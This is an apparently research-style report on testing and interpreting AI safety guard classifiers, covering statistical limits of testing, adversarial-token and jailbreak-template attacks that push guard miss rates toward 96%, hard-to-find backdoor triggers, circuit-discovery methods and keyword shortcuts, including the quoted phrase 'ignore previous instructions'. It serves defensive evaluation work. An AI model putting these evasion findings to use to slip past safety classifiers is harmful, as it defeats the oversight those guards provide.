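The most important assumption is that the texts a model receives in use resemble those in the test. Take the guard from the previous section that misses every attack written as an invoice. If invoices make up one in a million test attacks, the guard will almost certainly pass 10,000 tests. But it will miss most attacks on a company whose attackers send mostly invoices. Kaur makes the general argument that, without some assumption linking the two sets of texts, a clean test places no upper limit on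 the failure rate in use.

Kaur also compared 9,089 real user queries with prompts from AdvBench and a similar benchmark. By two measures, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. The queries were ordinary traffic, though, and attacks should differ from ordinary traffic. A comparison with real attacks would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

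### Inputs that an attacker picks

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the share of randomly drawn texts on which a guard fails, but attackers choose their texts and need only one that gets through. A guard that misses one attack in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of catching every attack in a random test of 10,000. An attacker who finds a text that the guard misses can keep using it, and the guard's miss rate on that person's attacks is then 100%.

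Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how large this difference can be. They tested 15 models on 100 clearly unsafe prompts, with 100 safe prompts as a control. They altered the prompts with changes that preserve the meaning, published attacks on language models' safety training, and a few added tokens chosen by a gradient-guided search.

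The 15 models had between 1.5 and 9.2 billion parameters, and none was an encoder. Thirteen were guards fine-tuned from generative language models, and the other two were versions of Mistral, a general language model, instructed to act as guards.

The models missed an average of about 7% of the unaltered unsafe prompts. Adding one token raised the average miss rate to 44.5%, and individual models ranged from 8% to 97%. Adding two tokens raised the average to 78%, and adding four raised it to 96%. Llama Guard 3 8B, the most downloaded of these guards, missed one of the 100 unaltered prompts and 54 with one token added.

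IBM's Granite Guardian 3 8B is an even clearer case, because it missed none of the 100 unaltered prompts. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3% on its miss rate. The model missed 32 prompts with one added token and 97 with four. The bound was valid for prompts like those in the original test, but the search had produced different ones.

An average miss rate can also understate the risk from an attacker who can try many jailbreaks on the same prompt. Bassani and Sanchez combined each of 100 unsafe prompts with 84 published jailbreak templates. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 10% of the combinations, but every prompt got past it with at least one template. The same was true of nine of the 15 models tested.

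Bassani and Sanchez caution against treating their good results as evidence of robustness, because 100 very explicit prompts can reveal weaknesses but cannot rule them out.

The study establishes less about encoders, whose miss rates under the same search could be higher or lower. The search requires only a score with a gradient, which an encoder guard also provides, so there is no reason to assume that encoders are immune.

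A tester can respond by playing the attacker, and a failed attempt to break a guard is then some evidence that the guard is sound. Kaur warns against counting it generously. An expert who sends a hundred inputs, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial, because the inputs are not independent. How much the trial is worth depends on two rates: q₁, the chance that such a campaign breaks a weak guard, and q₀, the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. A failed campaign favours the acceptable guard by the factor

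(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, the factor is 9, and a single failed campaign is substantial evidence. Raising q₀ to 0.85 lowers the factor to 1.5, because the campaign then succeeds against nearly every model. Kaur chose these values for illustration. To measure q₁, testers need to run the campaign on a model with a known weakness, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report q₁.

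### Triggers that random tests miss

Adaptive tests work best when a model's responses give the tester something to follow. A backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, may give almost nothing. Suppose the trigger is one exact sequence of three tokens. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the number of possible sequences is

30,000³ = 2.7 × 10¹³

A vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens allows about 27 trillion three-token sequences. If one of them is the trigger, a tester who tries 10,000 at random has about one chance in 2.7 billion of finding it. At 245 texts per second, trying every sequence once would take about 3,500 years, while trying each token on its own would take about two minutes. Exhaustive testing is therefore practical for one-token faults in a given text, but it quickly becomes impractical as the sequence grows.

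Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts this in general terms. If a random test input contains a trigger with probability ε, then detecting the trigger with a probability of at least 1 − η takes

m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

tests. With η at 5%, this is the rule of three solved for the number of tests. For the three-token trigger it gives about 8 × 10¹³. Srivastava also proves that adapting need not help. If the triggers are scattered as if at random and the model otherwise behaves exactly like a safe one, the chance of meeting a trigger in m tests is at most mε, whatever strategy the tester uses.

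The person who planted the trigger does not have this difficulty and can include the trigger in every attack. Premise 2 is well supported here, at least for black-box tests.

However, Srivastava's result assumes that a backdoored encoder behaves exactly like a clean one unless the full trigger is present. A real backdoored encoder might shift its score slightly when a text contains part of the trigger, and a search that uses scores or gradients could follow that shift. A trigger made of common words would also be easier to guess than an arbitrary sequence. The result therefore limits what testing can guarantee, but it doesn't show that testers will miss any particular backdoor.

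### What a failure leaves open

Testing revealed all the failures above without anyone examining an attention head. It also measures what users experience. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes this a main argument for black-box audits, since their results are faithful to how the system behaves and the same audit works on any type of model. An auditor who finds a suspicious component inside a guard still has to run the guard to learn whether that component ever changes a verdict.

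Good tests can narrow down the cause of a failure. IBM's Granite Guardian 3 2B detected all 100 unsafe prompts in each of five versions of one published attack template, but it also flagged all the safe prompts when Bassani and Sanchez put them into the same template. When they reworded the template without changing its logic, the model missed between 55 and 98 of the unsafe prompts, depending on the version. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned to recognise the template's wording. Bassani and Sanchez suspect that its training data contained this attack or similar ones, but could not confirm it because the developers had not published enough detail.

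The tests don't show which words the model reacts to. They also don't show whether it fails to represent the underlying request or represents it and then overrides it, and these two failures call for different repairs. Shire and Kim's false-alarm results don't establish a mechanism either. No threshold gave any of their three classifiers both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the harmless prompts from public collections. They attribute this to the classifiers having learned the wrong features rather than to poor calibration, but they present that as an interpretation.

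The extent of a failure is also hard to determine, because testers can measure it only across the factors they think to vary. DistilBERT detected nearly all the attacks in most of Shire and Kim's subject areas but only 43.5% of those in texts about code. If they had left code out, their results would not have shown this gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that one of the main limits of evaluation is that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model will fail.

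The limits of behavioural testing matter most when repairing a model. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing offers one main remedy, training the model on the examples it got wrong, and that this may leave the underlying problem in place. Shire and Kim tried a version of this remedy by retraining both encoders with additional harmless prompts that resembled attacks. False alarms nearly disappeared on the 600 test prompts they wrote for the purpose, but many remained on the 872 from public collections. Adding more training prompts of the same kind did not close the gap, and they did not test whether adding prompts closer to the public ones would.

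A behavioural test exposed the incomplete repair, which counts in favour of testing. But a developer with only the 600 purpose-written prompts would have seen the false alarms vanish and concluded that the fault was gone. Knowing which components produced the false alarms would let the developer also check whether retraining had changed them, though this check depends on having identified the components correctly.

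## How a circuit is found in an encoder and how far to trust it

A developer who wants to know whether retraining has changed the components behind a false alarm must first find those components. The methods for finding them come mostly from research on decoders. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reviews circuit analyses of decoders, but the BERT studies it reviews are mainly about attention patterns, where linguistic information sits across the layers, and how many heads can be removed. Researchers have also examined individual heads in toxicity classifiers and built patching tools for retrievers, but all the reliability tests described below used decoders.

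### Criteria for a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a model's computational graph that causes a given behaviour, such as flagging the record "Password updated." The graph's nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects each node to any later node that can read its output from the residual stream.

A circuit is necessary if the behaviour disappears when an analyst removes the circuit from the model. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the analyst removes everything else. Faithfulness puts a number on sufficiency:

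F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a metric for the behaviour. The full model scores m(M), the model with only the circuit intact scores m(C), and the model with every component replaced scores m(∅). A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's score. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that faithfulness can exceed 1. Suppose a guard scores 4 as the full model, −2 with every component replaced, and 5 with only the circuit intact. The circuit's faithfulness is then 7/6, or about 1.17. This could happen if the circuit left out heads that push the score towards "safe".

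The whole model always has a faithfulness of 1, so analysts also want the circuit to be small. These two aims can produce a misleading circuit when the model has two routes to the same output, because one route is enough for high faithfulness and dropping the other makes the circuit smaller. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore also examines completeness, which requires a circuit to include every important path to the output. The paper measures completeness by removing the circuit and checking how much the model's output changes.

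### Paired inputs and a metric

Most studies follow a workflow that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues pieced together from earlier work (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). An analyst picks a behaviour, collects inputs that produce it and chooses a metric. The analyst then decides how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads and MLP blocks, tests the parts and discards those that make little difference.

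The inputs come in pairs. The clean input produces the behaviour, and the corrupted input is nearly identical but does not. For the guard's false alarm, the clean input could be "Password updated." and the corrupted one "Address updated.", if the guard lets the second one through. "Clean" means only that the behaviour is present, so the guard can be wrong on a clean input.

The two texts should differ only in the feature under study, because any other difference will also affect the result. They also need the same number of tokens, since most methods compare activations position by position. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that discards pairs of unequal length by default. The library can also check in advance whether the model gets enough of the examples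 right and whether the two texts in each pair produce clearly different scores.

For a guard, the natural metric is the logit difference:

m = z(unsafe) − z(safe)

For a retriever, the metric compares two documents for the same query:

m = s(q,d⁺) − s(q,d⁻)

Here d⁺ is the document whose high rank the auditor wants to explain, and d⁻ is a competitor. A single relevance score would be a poor metric, because a component that raises every document's score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. With dot products, the effect of a change inside the retriever is easy to write down. If the change turns the query vector f(q) into f*(q), the metric moves by

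(f*(q) − f(q)) · (g(d⁺) − g(d⁻))

If the encoding of d⁺ changes instead, the metric moves by f(q) · (g*(d⁺) − g(d⁺)), and the competitor's score stays the same.

### Patching one component

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. The analyst runs the clean input and stores the activations, then runs the corrupted input, and finally runs the corrupted input again with one component's activation restored from the clean run. The share of the effect that the patch restores is

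recovery = (m(patched) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

Suppose the guard's logit difference is 4 on "Password updated." and −2 on the corrupted text, "Address updated." The auditor restores one attention head, and the logit difference on the corrupted text rises to 1. The recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so this head alone restores half of the effect.

The share of the effect that a patch restores depends on the metric. As probabilities of "unsafe", the three scores are 0.982, 0.119 and 0.731, and the same patch restores 71% of the effect. Some effects are also barely visible in probabilities. A patch that lowers a logit difference from −4 to −6 lowers the probability only from 0.018 to 0.002. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because researchers who measure probability can miss components that work against the answer.

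Analysts can also patch in the opposite direction by inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls this noising and the restoring version denoising. A large drop under noising indicates that the component is necessary, and a large recovery under denoising indicates that it is sufficient.

Ablation needs no second text. The analyst replaces the component's output with zeros or with its average over many texts.

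The smaller BERT has 144 attention heads, so an auditor can patch or ablate each one in turn. With 100 pairs, this takes 14,400 runs. At 245 texts per second, the speed that Jeon and colleagues measured for an encoder of similar size, the runs would take about a minute. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that patching took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor to recover a known circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI decoder that also has 12 layers of 12 heads.

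The auditor then averages each head's effect over the pairs, ranks the heads, and adds them to the circuit from the highest down until it reaches a target such as 80% faithfulness. The final faithfulness must be measured on texts that were not used to select the heads, just as a classifier is tested on held-out data. The auditor also has to measure the heads together rather than add up their separate effects, because two heads that each restore half of the effect may restore little more than half together.

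### Finding the connections

A list of important heads does not show how information passes between them, so an analyst can test edges as well as nodes to find the connections.

ACDC, the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues propose, automates this search. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it tries removing one incoming edge, which means replacing the signal along that edge with its value from the corrupted run. It then compares the output probabilities with those of the full model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The edge stays out if

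D(M‖H without the edge) − D(M‖H) < τ

Here H is the part of the graph that remains so far, and τ is a threshold the analyst sets. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. On a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a year with a later one, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

ACDC tends to miss heads that work against the model's answer, and it recovered them only at very low thresholds. When a guard misses an attack, an auditor may most need to find the heads that push towards "safe".

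The smaller BERT has the same layout as GPT-2 Small, so its graph should have about the same number of edges. Testing each edge on 100 pairs would take roughly three and a half hours at the speed above. Larger models take much longer, so researchers developed approximations.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once from the model's gradients. For an edge from node u to node v, Seth and colleagues give the score as

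score(u→v) = (x(u) − x′(u)) · ∂m/∂x(v)

The bracketed term is the difference between u's clean and corrupted outputs. The gradient on the right measures how strongly the metric responds to a small change in v's input. Their product estimates how far the metric would fall if the analyst patched the edge.

This estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly with the input, so it fails where the model's response levels off. Suppose the metric rises one-for-one with a component's input until the input reaches 1, then stays flat. If the clean input is 3 and the corrupted input is 0, patching would lower the metric by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

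EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean values. In the example, the gradient is 1 along a third of the way and 0 along the rest, so the average is one third. Multiplying it by the difference of 3 gives the correct effect of 1. Using more points takes more compute, but still far less than patching every edge.

Path patching tests the effect of a head along a chosen route, whereas ordinary patching changes the head's output for every later component at once. Suppose a head in layer 3 affects the guard's score. It might write to the final vector directly, or it might supply information to a head in layer 9 that then raises the score. To test the second possibility, the auditor changes the layer-3 head's output only where the layer-9 head reads it. *APP* (2025) counts path patching among the most widely used techniques for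 finding circuits.

Patching one head at a time takes less work, but it may not be enough to find a whole circuit. Zhang and Nanda used a task in which GPT-2 Small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers had already traced the circuit for this task by hand and found three main heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda patched single heads and used the logit difference as the metric, they detected only one of the three. They conclude that finding the whole circuit takes both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

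*From Correlation to Cause* did find all three name movers by patching single heads. It patched them only at the last token and ranked them by recovery, whereas Zhang and Nanda patched each head at every position and counted only effects more than two standard deviations from the mean. Such choices can determine whether an auditor finds a head, even in a model small enough that every head can be tested.

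### What changes in an encoder

Changing a token in a decoder affects only its own position and later ones. Suppose a text has 60 tokens and the auditor changes the 40th. The first 39 positions have identical activations in both runs, so patching them has no effect. This leaves 21 positions for each of 144 heads, or 3,024 combinations of head and position to test. In an encoder, the change can reach every position within one layer, so there are up to 8,640 combinations. An auditor can test fewer by first patching each head at all positions at once, then testing positions separately only for the heads that matter.

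Pooling determines which of these positions' final vectors the model uses. In a classifier that uses only the special marker's final vector, the last layer's heads affect the score only through what they write at the marker. In a retriever that averages all token vectors, each of the 60 positions contributes a sixtieth of the average. Patching a last-layer head at a single position may therefore have a tiny effect even if the head's total effect across the text is large.

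Normalisation complicates the sums that circuit work relies on. GPT-2 rescales only the copy of the stream that each component reads. BERT rescales the stream itself after every attention layer and MLP block, which changes the size of what earlier heads wrote. An auditor can correct for this by recording the scaling factors during a run, but the factors vary from text to text.

Many retrievers use cosine similarity, which adds another rescaling and can reverse a component's apparent effect. With the query vector (1, 1), a component that changes a document's vector from (1, 1) to (4, 1) raises the dot product but lowers the cosine. The auditor therefore has to measure effects on the score the deployed system uses.

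A guard is easier to analyse than a decoder in one respect, because it has two labels instead of an output for each of tens of thousands of tokens. A component's direct effect on the verdict is therefore a single number, the dot product of what the component wrote with the difference between the two labels' weight vectors. But analysts of decoders can also check which words a component promotes for a hint about its function, and a guard's labels give no such hint. In a retriever, a component's direct effect is measured along the query vector, so the same component in the document encoder can help with one query and hurt with another.

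Some methods do support encoders. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents CD-T, which works on both BERT-like and GPT-like models. CD-T splits every activation into a part that comes from the component under study and a remainder, then carries both parts through the later layers by fixed rules. This takes seconds and needs no hand-written pairs. However, all three tasks used to evaluate the circuits involve predicting the next token. Tests of CircuitKIT's most mature methods likewise used four families of decoders.

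Researchers can test a new method on GPT-2 Small by checking whether it recovers a circuit that others traced by hand, although Conmy and colleagues warn that the manual circuits probably contain errors too. Guards have no standard set of reference circuits. An auditor could create a reference circuit by training a deliberate shortcut into a copy of the guard, then check whether the method finds the shortcut.

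### Components that every task uses

The best evidence on whether a circuit is specific to one behaviour comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026). Li and Subramani studied five decoders with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, science questions and the task with Mary and John. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of components. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the examples.

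The circuits were consistent across examples. With EAP-IG, a task's circuit typically covered 88.6% of the components selected for a single example. On five of the six tasks, removing the circuit reduced accuracy clearly more than removing a random set of the same size and composition. From these results alone, an auditor would probably conclude that the circuits were sound.

But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits largely overlapped. In one model, all six shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general work that any task requires.

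A component of a guard can therefore pass a necessity test without being specific to the fault. Suppose an auditor removes a component and the false alarm on "Password updated." disappears. If the guard's recall on real attacks also collapses, the guard probably uses that component for classification in general, and removing it doesn't fix the guard. The auditor should measure how each removal affects several behaviours, such as false alarms about passwords, false alarms about other subjects, and detection of real attacks. A component is a good candidate for a shortcut only if removing it affects one of these much more than the others.

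We can't tell from these decoder results whether a guard would show more or less sharing than the decoders do. It might show less because it performs only one task, or more because all its behaviours end in the same two logits.

Smaller units do not solve the problem. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons inside the MLP blocks, the gap rose to 29.4 points with EAP-IG, but a task's circuit typically covered only 3.9% of the neurons selected for one example. In one model, they got a similar result with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. A neuron-level finding may therefore explain one false alarm well but be of little use to the auditor for the next.

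The circuit also depends on the method used to find it, and in Li and Subramani's comparison it depended more on the method than on the task. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average of 0.56.

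In BERT, two circuits that each contain 16 of the model's 156 heads and MLP blocks would have an index of 0.23 if they shared six components. Two random selections of that size would share one or two, so the methods do find something in common, but each circuit lacks ten of the other's components.

This disagreement should matter less for small encoders. EAP-IG and RelP both estimate the effect of patching, but in an encoder with 144 heads, an auditor can patch every head and measure the effect directly. The results of exact patching still depend on other choices.

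### Sensitivity to settings and data

Some researchers corrupt an input by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words, and others replace those words with similar ones. On the task with Mary and John, Zhang and Nanda found that the two methods picked out different heads under the same metric, and that noise made one head that normally helps with the task appear to hurt. They suspect that noise creates activations unlike any the model produces in normal use, and they recommend replacing words. For a guard, the corrupted text should therefore be another plausible record or email.

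The type of ablation can also change whether a head appears important. Suppose a head adds about 2 to the guard's logit difference on every text, varying by only 0.1. Replacing its output with zeros lowers the logit difference by about 2, so the head appears important. Replacing it with its average changes the logit difference by at most 0.1, because the head carries almost no information about the text.

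Zeros suit some questions better than averages do. An auditor who plans to delete a head, for example, needs to know what happens when its output is zero. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did poorly on two small artificial models when it used corrupted activations, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it used zeros. Seth and colleagues report that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. CircuitKIT therefore offers several types and reports each result separately. A guard's auditor can do the same and trust a component more if it matters under all of them.

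EAP-IG can also return significantly different circuits for different samples of the same dataset. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) addresses this known instability with a modified method, CEAP, which reduced the variation across four samples of 1,000 examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports an extreme effect of technical settings. In a Llama model, changing how EAP-IG combined examples and how it patched reduced the overlap with a reference circuit to a Jaccard index of 0.086.

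Seth and colleagues, by contrast, describe circuits from the same family of methods as highly stable across samples. The findings most likely differ because the unstable results concern edges, while CircuitKIT scores heads, MLP blocks or neurons. Li and Subramani also found that heads and MLP blocks recurred well. An auditor can probably be more confident that a head matters than that a particular connection does.

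Resampling is an easy check for a small encoder. Once the auditor has stored each head's effect on every pair, a program can draw new samples from these effects and rank the heads again without rerunning the model. A head that ranks near the top in nearly all samples is a more reliable finding than one that does so in half of them.

A good score should also be compared with chance. Hsu and colleagues found that their circuits were more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, even when the random circuits contained up to about 60% of the model. Conmy and colleagues instead ran discovery methods on "reset" models that lacked the trained ability. Two of ACDC's competitors still found subgraphs that fitted these models fairly well under some settings, which suggests that they can find circuits that do not exist. Both comparisons would take little compute to run on a guard.

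### Backup components

A search can also miss components that really matter, because others can take over from them. Chen and colleagues describe the problem with three types of logical gate, in which two components feed a later one. In an AND gate, the later component needs both. In an OR gate, either is enough. In an ADDER gate, each contributes its own share. Noising and denoising give different results:

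| Gate | Noising: corrupt one component in a clean run | Denoising: restore one component in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Behaviour lost | No recovery |
| OR | No loss | Full recovery |
| ADDER | Partial loss | Partial recovery |

Most discovery methods use noising, so they tend to miss OR gates or find only one of their two components. Chen and colleagues propose running both noising and denoising. A connection that appears only under noising belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only under denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears under both belongs to an ADDER gate.

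Chen and colleagues tested this on three tasks in GPT-2 Small. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model's performance more than removing a noising circuit with the same number of edges. In the task with Mary and John, the OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups. But the combined circuits were only about as faithful as the noising circuits, and they concede that their contribution is mainly theoretical. The sorting also works properly only if the noising and denoising circuits are about the same size.

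An incomplete circuit is particularly dangerous for an auditor who wants to repair a guard. Suppose one head causes a false alarm by responding to the word "password", and a second head does the same when the first is inactive. If the auditor finds and removes only the first head, the false alarm remains. Similarly, a developer trying to eliminate a backdoor might remove one route from the trigger to the output and leave another in place.

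The guard's threshold alone can make two heads look like an OR gate. Suppose the logit difference is −3 without either head, and each head adds 5. The difference is then 2 with one head and 7 with both, and the guard flags the text in both cases. An auditor who removes one head at a time and records only the label would conclude that neither head matters. Recording the logit difference would show that both do, because it drops by 5 when either one is removed.

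This does not help when a later component saturates, because the logit difference then barely moves either. The auditor can still remove heads in combination. Chen and colleagues consider it impractical to test all combinations in large models. But BERT's 144 heads form only 10,296 pairs, and testing each pair on 100 texts would take about 70 minutes at the speed above. Groups of three would take more than two days. In a small encoder, the auditor can therefore search exhaustively for single backups, but not for larger groups. The simplest check on the final circuit is to remove all of it and see whether the fault persists.

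### Two mechanisms in one circuit

Discovery methods normally average over a dataset and return one circuit, even if the model processes different examples differently. Rai and colleagues tested what happens when a dataset contains two unrelated tasks, arithmetic and recalling which object is in which box. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on the boxes. The box circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on arithmetic. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. An analyst who saw only the mixture circuit's scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

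The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that differed in wording, complexity or subject, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. In one case, faithfulness fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when a circuit for recalling the first object in a list was tested on recalling the eighth.

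This is a serious problem for an audit that looks for shortcuts. A guard might detect half of the attacks by their intent and the other half by a familiar phrase. A circuit found on the mixed set would contain both mechanisms, and its high faithfulness would not show that half of the detections depended on a shortcut.

An auditor can separate them by dividing the texts into groups, finding a circuit for each group and testing it on the others. Shire and Kim's DistilBERT detector did much worse on attacks in texts about code than in most other subject areas, so an auditor might group texts by subject. If the auditor doesn't know how to divide the texts, a program can group them by which edges received high scores. Rai and colleagues tried this on their decoders and recommend treating the groups as hypotheses to test. The method should also work on encoders, because it needs only a score for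 each edge on each text, but they did not test it on any.

### Altered inputs

Attackers can also write texts unlike any that the auditor used. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) reports that even small changes to the input can make a circuit lose its explanatory power, and argues that circuits need to be more robust before anyone uses them in safety-critical applications.

A circuit can have high average faithfulness and still fail to explain some texts. If its faithfulness is 1 on 95 texts and 0 on five, the average is 0.95, but the circuit explains nothing about those five, which could be the ones on which the guard fails. An auditor should therefore report the worst cases along with the average and search for inputs on which the circuit and the full guard give different scores. The auditor can use the same gradient-guided search that finds missed attacks, this time maximizing the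 difference between the two scores.

An auditor who has an attack that the guard misses can use it for patching by pairing the original text, which the guard flags, with the altered text, which it does not. The two texts must have the same number of tokens, so this works best when the attacker replaced words. If the attacker added tokens, the auditor can put neutral tokens in the corresponding positions of the original and confirm that the guard still flags it.

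If patching this pair identifies components outside the circuit found with ordinary attacks, the altered text affects the score by a route that the earlier audit did not cover. The auditor can then test those components on altered texts that were not used to find them.

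## Shortcut features in safety classifiers

An auditor can search for a circuit more easily if they already suspect what the classifier is doing wrong. With safety classifiers, auditors usually suspect a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. A shortcut feature is the cue such a rule relies on. It predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier is meant to detect.

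Training tends to produce shortcuts because simple cues are easy to learn. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a paper on the safety training of reasoning models, distinguishes a prompt's intent from surface cues such as the words "exploit" and "vulnerability". If these words occur mostly in harmful training prompts, a model that relies on them soon makes few training errors, and further training does little to teach it intent. The paper presents this explanation as an intuition, not a proof.

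### Shortcuts and legitimate cues

The phrase "ignore previous instructions" may well be an attack in an email that an agent reads, so a guard should respond to it, but the phrase is harmless in a security lecture that quotes it. Suppose a guard's logit difference is −2 for a typical text and the phrase adds 4. The lecture then scores 2, a probability of 0.88, and the guard flags it. A better guard would also add 4 for the phrase but subtract 5 for signs that the text is only quoting it, so the lecture would score −3, a probability of about 0.05.

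Both guards contain a component that responds to the phrase, so finding one does not establish a shortcut. To establish that, an auditor must check whether the rest of the text can change the result. Context can also mislead a guard. If a guard lets through anything that looks like a lecture, an attacker can put a real instruction inside one.

Identity terms are a different kind of hard case. Hateful text needs a target, so group names are more common in it than elsewhere, and a moderation filter has to register them. But a group's name is never an offence by itself, so the filter should combine it with evidence of hostility. If the name raises the score without that evidence, the filter has a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) give the example of a guard that wrongly labels a request for a social media campaign about obesity as harmful.

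A tester can check whether a classifier relies on the cue or the intent by changing one and keeping the other fixed. The classifier relies on the cue if its verdict changes when only the cue changes, or stays the same when only the intent changes.

### Keyword bias

Tasawong and colleagues looked for words that could serve as shortcuts in the training data of guard models. For each word w and label y, they computed the local mutual information:

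LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y|w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is how often the word and the label occur together, and the logarithm measures how much the word raises the chance of the label. Suppose half of all training prompts are harmful. A word that appears in 10% of prompts, 80% of them harmful, scores 0.08 × ln 1.6 ≈ 0.038. A word that appears in 0.1% of prompts, all of them harmful, scores only about 0.0007. The measure therefore favours common words and could miss a rare one that predicts the label perfectly.

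In the training data of WildGuard, a guard model with seven billion parameters, the five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". The safe examples were mostly questions and the harmful ones mostly commands.

Tasawong and colleagues tested whether guards use such words by giving WildGuard and NemoGuard meaningless strings of words associated with harmful prompts. Both guards generally rejected more of the strings as the number of these words grew, unlike with strings of random words. The researchers also appended words associated with safe prompts to 683 harmful prompts. WildGuard then wrongly accepted up to 20 of the prompts and NemoGuard up to 135. Judging by their recall on this benchmark, the guards missed about 5 and 40 without the added words, so the additions roughly tripled or quadrupled the misses. WildGuard still detected 97% of the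 prompts.

The study also tested six guards, all decoders with seven to nine billion parameters, on six benchmarks. WildGuard's precision was 98.4% on XSTest, whose safe prompts contain about the same mix of keywords as its training data, and 39.9% on OR-Bench, whose safe prompts contain many more harmful-sounding words. Precision also depends on how many safe prompts a benchmark contains, so the keywords may not explain the whole difference. WildGuard detected 91.5% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, although their vocabulary resembles that of safe prompts, with 36% safe-associated words and 14% harmful-associated words. This is evidence against the idea that WildGuard mainly counts keywords.

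Tasawong and colleagues then tried to subtract the effect of keywords. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys the meaning and keeps the vocabulary, and used the score of the shuffled prompt as an estimate of the keyword effect:

corrected score = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X)

The weight λ depends on the share of associated keywords in the prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction. Correcting for harmful-associated words at full strength raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-associated words had the opposite effect. The keywords had been leading to correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, as expected of partly legitimate cues.

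All of this evidence comes from training data and outputs. Shuffling removes grammar and fixed phrases along with meaning, so it only roughly estimates the effect of single words. An auditor could get a better estimate by replacing one word in an intact sentence, without examining the model's internals. Activation patching on the same pair of sentences would also show which attention heads carry the word's effect, and whether other words act through the same heads.

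### Over-blocking caused by trigger words

The clearest evidence of keyword shortcuts in encoder guards comes from false alarms. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless prompts containing words that are common in prompt injections. They ranked words by frequency in attack data and in harmless data, and selected those that ranked much higher in the attack data. A language model and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 sentences with one of the remaining words, 113 with two and 113 with three, and the researchers checked by hand that all were harmless.

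The table gives the share of texts that each guard flagged. The ordinary harmless texts and the attacks come from other public benchmarks. All the guards except Llama Guard 3 are encoders.

| Guard | NotInject | Ordinary harmless texts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Protect AI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
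| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

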